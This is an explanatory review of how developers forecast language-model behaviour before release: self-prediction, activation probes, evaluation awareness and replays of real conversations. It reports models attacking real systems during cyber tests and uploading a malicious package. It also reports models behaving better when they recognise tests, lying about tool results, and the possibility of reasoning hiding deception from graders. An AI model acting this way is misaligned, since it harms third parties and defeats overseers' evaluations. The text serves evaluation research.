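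Later studies disagree about how far the advantage extends. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have privileged access to their own behaviour, though success on one task doesn't simply carry over to others. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that models' descriptions of themselves are generic, so they fit other models about as well. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a test in which a model must judge from a sentence whether the temperature was high or low when it wrote the sentence, and do so better than a different model given the same prompt and sentence. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues found no such advantage for temperature. It concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

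A model may predict its own behaviour better than others do without anything like self-observation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have this advantage, but attributes it to each model's access to its own learned concepts. On this view, the results don't show that a model is aware of how it processes a prompt.

### Asking for a probability

A developer can also ask a model how likely it is to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did this for 1,140 Python tasks before the models attempted them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would pass from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models showed an improving trend.

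In a second experiment, models could accept or decline nine programming contracts in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose contracts that each model had a 50 percent chance of completing. Accepting all or none would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect predictor would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted and roughly broke even.

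Sonnet's AUROC did not improve during the experiment. Sonnet could already rank the contracts to some extent, but this was of little use while it accepted nearly all of them. The shop can make the same adjustment itself by choosing its cut-off from past results instead of trusting the stated probabilities.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tried longer jobs, asking three models about 100 difficult software problems. Before the attempt, a model could read the code but not change or run it:

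| Model | Actual success rate | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after seeing the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

With only 100 problems, these scores are imprecise, and the apparent advantage of predicting before the attempt could be chance. The overconfidence is much clearer. Gemini's predictions before the attempt averaged 99 percent. Always predicting 99 percent would give a Brier score of about 0.76 on its results, compared with 0.17 for always predicting 22 percent.

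Asking several models for predictions doesn't necessarily help. Before the attempt, the three models agreed on whether a solution would pass for 87 percent of the problems, but only 13 percent of these shared predictions were right. Adjusting the predicted probabilities to match past outcomes can make them accurate on average. When GPT-5.2 Codex reviewed finished solutions, this adjustment cut its average calibration error from 42 percentage points to one. But the adjustment rescales the predictions without changing their order, so it couldn't make the model better at identifying the failures.

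### Probes

The numbers inside a model may contain information about its chances that its stated confidence leaves out. *Activations* are the numbers that a network computes on the way from the text to the token scores. They include the hidden state of each token at each layer. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these activations to predict some property of the model's behaviour. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

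z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations, and training sets the weights w₁ to w_d and the constant b. The probe predicts success if z is above a threshold, usually zero. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses the common version that also converts z into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). For example, if three activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, their weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −1, and the constant is −0.2, then z = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the predicted chance of success is about 65 percent.

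*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) shows how researchers train such a probe:

1. They give the model a programming task and save the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes any code.
2. They let the model write its code, run the task's unit tests and label the hidden state "pass" or "fail".
3. They set some tasks aside for testing. On the rest, they put the activations on a common scale and combine them into a smaller set of numbers that keeps 95 percent of the variation.
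4. They fit the probe to the labels, then use it to predict the results on the tasks they set aside.

The probe's AUROC averaged 0.881 over 50 random splits of the tasks. Prompt length alone scored 0.657, so a probe could have done fairly well just by detecting long prompts. To prevent this, the researchers first removed the part of each activation that was linearly predictable from prompt length.

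Researchers have to choose which of a model's layers to probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained a probe for every combination of layer and candidate token position, selected one, and then ran it on the test data only once, so that a lucky selection could not inflate the final score.

The same study found a limit to linear probes. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length before answering, a linear probe scored 0.64, while a small neural network reading the same activations scored 0.76. This suggests the activations still contained some information that a linear probe could no longer extract.

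In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used trivia questions to train linear probes on the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On other sets of factual questions, the probes were better at predicting whether a model would answer correctly than the model's stated confidence or predictors without access to the activations.

Google has added probes to its deployed Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe takes little extra compute because it uses activations the model computes anyway. The model does have to process the prompt first, so the prediction comes before the reply but still requires some computation. Probes also require access to the activations, which companies that rent a model from a provider usually don't have.

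### When the topic or style changes

A probe learns whatever separates successes from failures in its training data. If most of the refund assistant's failures in that data involve angry customers, the probe may learn to detect anger. It will then do well on similar messages, but it will miss a failure involving a polite customer with a gift card and wrongly flag angry customers whom the assistant handles correctly.

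A change in customers' writing style can also make the threshold unsuitable. Suppose customers start writing in text-message slang, which shifts each activation hᵢ by some amount sᵢ. Every score then changes by w₁s₁ + … + w_d s_d, whether the assistant succeeds or not. If that sum is −1, a message that would have scored 1, for a predicted 73 percent chance of success, now scores 0, for a predicted 50 percent chance. The order of the messages is unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same, but the shop will send too many of them to an employee. If the new style also changes which activations accompany failure, the order will get worse too.

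Probes for deception have a similar weakness, because somebody has to supply labelled examples of deceptive text. The easy way to get them is to instruct a model to lie. A probe trained on those examples may detect the instruction instead of the lie, and so miss a model that deceives a user without being asked to. A fair test therefore needs lies that arise in some other way, along with honest replies on the same topics and in the same style.

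### Reading a property and showing that the model uses it

A probe can find information in a model's activations that does not determine the reply. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to predict the multiple-choice answers of a looped model, which passes text through the same layers several times. On 155 questions that the model answered incorrectly, the probe picked the correct option 69.7 percent of the time and the option the model chose 17.4 percent of the time.

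Another test compared pairs of answers in which the model had chosen different options for the same question. The probe matched the model's choice 54 percent of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance. It had apparently learned to detect which option was correct, but could not predict which one the model would choose on a particular run.

To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can add a multiple of the probe's weights to the hidden state, which raises the probe's score, and compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction. Liu and Chu similarly forced the hidden states of two equivalent prompts to match.

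Suppose a probe predicts fairly well when the refund assistant will promise too much, but raising the probe's score this way produces no more bad promises than a random change does. The probe may be detecting the customer's anger, which often comes before a bad promise even if the model doesn't use that particular signal to produce one. The shop could still use the probe to decide which messages an employee should answer, but suppressing the signal inside the model probably wouldn't stop the bad promises.

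## Do test results predict what happens in real use?

Suppose the shop has a large suite and accurate graders, and the refund assistant promises too much in 1 percent of test cases. The rate with real customers in December could still be far higher or lower. The suite may leave out some things customers do, or include others in the wrong proportions. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

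### Missing uses and wrong proportions

Suppose December's messages fall into three groups:

| Group | Share of real messages | Share of the suite | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund requests | 85% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Upset customers | 10% | 50% | 8% |
| Messages with an old email from the shop pasted in | 5% | 0% | 20% |

The suite gives a failure rate of 4.25 percent, while the true rate is about 2.2 percent. If the developer reweights the first two groups to match real traffic, the estimate falls to 1.3 percent. This is too low because reweighting cannot supply a result for a group with no test cases.

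The case missing from a set of tests can be very specific. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misbehaviour. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. Anthropic has since added one, but expects other gaps remain. It describes building evaluations that represent behaviour in deployment as an open research problem.

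Kissane and colleagues argue that how much a failure found in a test reveals about real use depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise there and whether the model would behave the same way outside an audit.

### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* can mean either a model's ability to tell that it is being tested or its stated belief that it is. A model might easily recognise a test suite for refund requests in which every customer writes tidy sentences about order A173. Researchers need to measure the ability, the statements and the effect on behaviour separately, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour.

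To measure the ability, they show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that the best of the nine models in that study reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' transcripts. (Guessing would score 0.5.)

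Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether somebody would use the output or grade it, and used the share of "test" answers as the transcript's score. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

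Questions that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another, so the researchers used a separate fifth of the transcripts to choose a set for each model. They treat the results as an upper limit on how well a model would spot tests unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

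Probes can test whether a model's activations distinguish tests from real use, without asking the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. As with other probes, this result doesn't show that the models use the information.

### Saying so

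A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions that the model may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, that this happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in up to a third of runs in some tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one model's alignment because its output mentioned being in a test so often.

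These rates are a lower limit on how often models recognise tests. Models that don't reason in writing before they answer mention tests less than 1 percent of the time, but they may still recognise them. The UK AI Security Institute therefore measures both whether models can tell tests from real use and whether they tend to do so. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined both in four models, and separately tested whether those models would sabotage safety research.

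A model can also write that it is in a test when it isn't. In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 real systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation. Anthropic at first concluded that the model had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated.

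Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. Its researchers reran the model from points in the transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model's output mentioned more possible harm, but the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown each piece of evidence on its own were much more likely to interpret it as a sign of a real system. Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements about them.

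### Acting on it

Apollo Research could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception came partly from evaluation awareness, Fortune (2025) reported. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic suspected a fairly harmless mechanism in which recognising a test makes ethical principles more salient to the model, without any intent to deceive. The shop would have the same problem either way, because its assistant would follow the rule about promises more carefully in tests than with customers.

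To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and keep everything else the same. Li and colleagues cite several teams that did this by altering the activations associated with awareness, which shifted models' behaviour on safety tests. Kissane and colleagues cite *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) for the point that a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation.

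*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a simpler experiment from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, then gave it coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. It cheated significantly less when the instructions described the task as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour. The same description made no significant difference to the model before this training. The description also told the model what the testers wanted, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model works out for itself that it is in a test.

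The risk report claims that evaluation awareness only partially undermines Anthropic's assessments of its models' alignment. thezvi objects that it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if a model is dangerously misaligned. The second point is a good one, because a model that behaves well everywhere will get the same results whether or not it recognises a test. Awareness therefore undermines the assessments most for the models the tests are meant to catch.

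A model's awareness that it is being tested can make its behaviour look worse as well as better. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30 percent rate may be weak evidence of what they would do to a real system.

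### Replaying real conversations

One way to reduce all three problems is to take the test inputs from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. Their method, *deployment simulation*, replays past conversations with a new model and has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
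2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a grader for each, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

For the refund assistant, the developer might take November's chats, cut each one off after a customer's message and have the new version write the next reply. If 40 of 20,000 replies promise too much, the developer would forecast that 0.2 percent of replies in December will do the same. The sample includes messages from upset customers and pasted emails about as often as customers send them, so nobody has to think of these cases in advance.

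Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the conversations used the "Thinking" versions of these models and came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying information. They also excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results don't cover these.

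The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate, extremism and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include inventing facts, misstating what a tool returned and claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 graded the last reply in each conversation for every category.

For the three older models, the researchers did their analysis after the outcomes were known. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set of forecasts.

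### How accurate were the forecasts?

The table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4 and three of the worst, as cases per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
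| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly. In the last row, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. *Calculator hacking* means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. Overall, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low, including 8 of the 11 for harmful content, and an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

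Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, on nine categories of harmful content across three changes of model. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional evaluations also draw on real traffic. Among cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time, and the challenging prompts 54 percent. Across all 20 categories, with the same threshold, the simulation was right 84 percent of the time.

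The 92 and 54 percent are 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, so the full set of 27 cases also matters to a developer. There, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times. Three of the simulation's extra successes came from extremism. The challenging prompts had produced no extremist replies from any of the models, so they could not predict a direction, and the researchers counted this as wrong each time. This is a real weakness, and replaying ordinary traffic avoids it. In the other categories, the two methods were about equally good at predicting direction, with 17 correct predictions for the simulation and 16 for the challenging prompts.

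The simulation predicted the size of the rates more accurately than challenging prompts did in six of nine categories. Challenging prompts don't give a real-world rate directly, so the researchers estimated one from the relationship between each category's test results and real rates in earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, this estimate was 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the simulation forecast 12.0 and the real rate was 11.4. The researchers corrected an error in the prompt-based estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the comparison as confirmatory.

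A harder rival was the assumption that every rate would stay as it was under GPT-5.2. The registered comparison used this score for each category, where p is the forecast and q is the real rate:

score = −(q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p))

Lower scores are better, and the best possible forecast is p = q. The simulation scored better than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study gives no evidence that it forecasts better overall. The average depends heavily on a few common categories. Leaving out invented facts would have made the simulation's average the better one, while leaving out lying about tools would have made it worse by a much larger margin. The simulation's forecast was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less.

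Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the real rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 with the old GPT-5.2 rates.

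The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested less. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is the only significant new kind that the researchers know of in this traffic. Their search found it in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so the method could have warned OpenAI in time. The simulation can therefore discover a behaviour in one model and later badly misjudge how common it will be in another. For GPT-5.4, a search of real conversations found nothing new. The team concludes that no new kind occurs more than about three times in 100,000 replies, assuming the search catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample.

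### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. Write r(5.4→5.2) for GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) for its rate on its own, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then:

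r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the total error. The first factor on the right is the *input error*, since only the source of the conversations changes. The second is the *environment error*, since only the conditions change. If old conversations double the rate and poor conditions halve it, the errors cancel and the forecast looks perfect.

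Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed this. Only forecasts for later models can show how much the fix helps.

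Using the latest traffic instead of months of older conversations might reduce the input error. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed system prompts during these periods, so the comparison is uncertain.

### Does the model recognise a replay?

Williams and colleagues compared real conversations, replayed conversations and traditional tests, all with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each transcript came from a test. Two monitors also read the model's reasoning. One looked for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and the other looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how somebody will check or score its work.

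| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure. The copy of GPT-5.2 seemed to recognise traditional tests mostly by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

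These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.97, well above the 0.76 to 0.89 that Li and colleagues found. The two studies used different collections of tests and real conversations, so the higher figure doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is unusually good at recognising tests. Together, the studies show that how recognisable tests seem depends on what they are compared with.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues a conversation whose earlier replies came from an older one, which might reveal that the conversation is a replay. Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's earlier version of the technique by having models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in a conversation. The original model still influenced how test-like the conversation seemed, accounting for 8 to 11 percent of the variation in scores however many messages they replaced. They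 recommend using conversations from the same family of models where possible, as OpenAI's replays do.

When GPT-5.4 was tested on conversations from GPT-5.2, its reasoning mentioned an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, close to the 2.2 in real use. This offers some reassurance for models in the same family, but GPT-5.4 may have recognised the tests without mentioning it.

### Agents that use tools

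Replaying old chats is harder when the model can take actions. If a new refund agent replays a chat from November, it may look up an order that has since changed, or pay the customer a second time. Testing an agent on the live system could therefore cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead have another language model write what each tool would have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees used Codex, its coding agent, and gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

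- the original session, so that a repeated tool call can get the same result as before
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands safely
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

In a test of realism, GPT-5.4 saw the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5 percent of the time when the simulator had all four kinds, which is almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. The sessions all came from cases where OpenAI had the complete code, so they were probably easier to reconstruct than most. Even if a model can't spot the simulation, an agent may still behave differently in it. More direct evidence comes from replays of GPT-5.4's own sessions, in which it misbehaved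 at similar rates to the real ones.

The bank Nubank tests its customer service agents with a simpler kind of simulation, described in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026). Tools that only read information may stay live, while tools that change something return made-up results in the right format. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes and has exposed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. The simulation doesn't test what happens behind the tools, such as delays or whether a payment goes through, so the bank combines it with live evaluation before deciding what to deploy. A shop could copy this approach without a large archive of past chats.

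A single replayed reply may also be too short a test for an agent. Anthropic replayed moments from three of its four incidents with newer models, but warned that the results might not reliably show how likely those models were to misbehave. Each model continued from another model's actions and usually wrote only one turn. If it had started from the beginning, it might never have reached that point, or might have reached a worse one. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their main forecasts concern chat, where a single reply matters more.

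### Using public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat the main study because they don't have OpenAI's conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three newer models each responded to 100,000 of these conversations.

The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. For the categories that depend on that reasoning, hiding it from the grader raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

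This is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but often not accurate enough to choose between two similar models. The WildChat data also came from people using OpenAI's models, so the data may work less well for other companies' products.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay can show only failures that occur in the conversations it includes. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 percent chance of containing even one case. Developers can improve on this by replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose 1 percent of messages mention a gift card, and the refund assistant fails badly on one in 10,000 of those. The overall rate is one in a million. A million randomly chosen messages would contain about one failure, while a million gift card messages would contain about 100,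 and the developer could multiply their failure rate by 0.01 to get the overall rate. This works only if somebody already suspects gift cards. (Extreme-value forecasts are another way to estimate rare failures from a sample.)

Past conversations also can't include uses that a new model makes possible. If the shop lets its assistant book couriers for the first time, the chats from November won't show how customers will use that feature.

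A forecast and the measured outcome can agree and both be wrong, because the same graders measure both. If a grader misses half of all bad promises both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. Developers can check for this by having people grade a sample, then use the results to correct the rates.

Some of the categories also depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's grader counts a fact as invented only if the reasoning indicates that the model's claim is untrue. If a future model stopped including such indications in its reasoning, the measured rate would fall towards zero in both the simulation and real use. The forecast would then seem accurate even if the model misled people as often as before.
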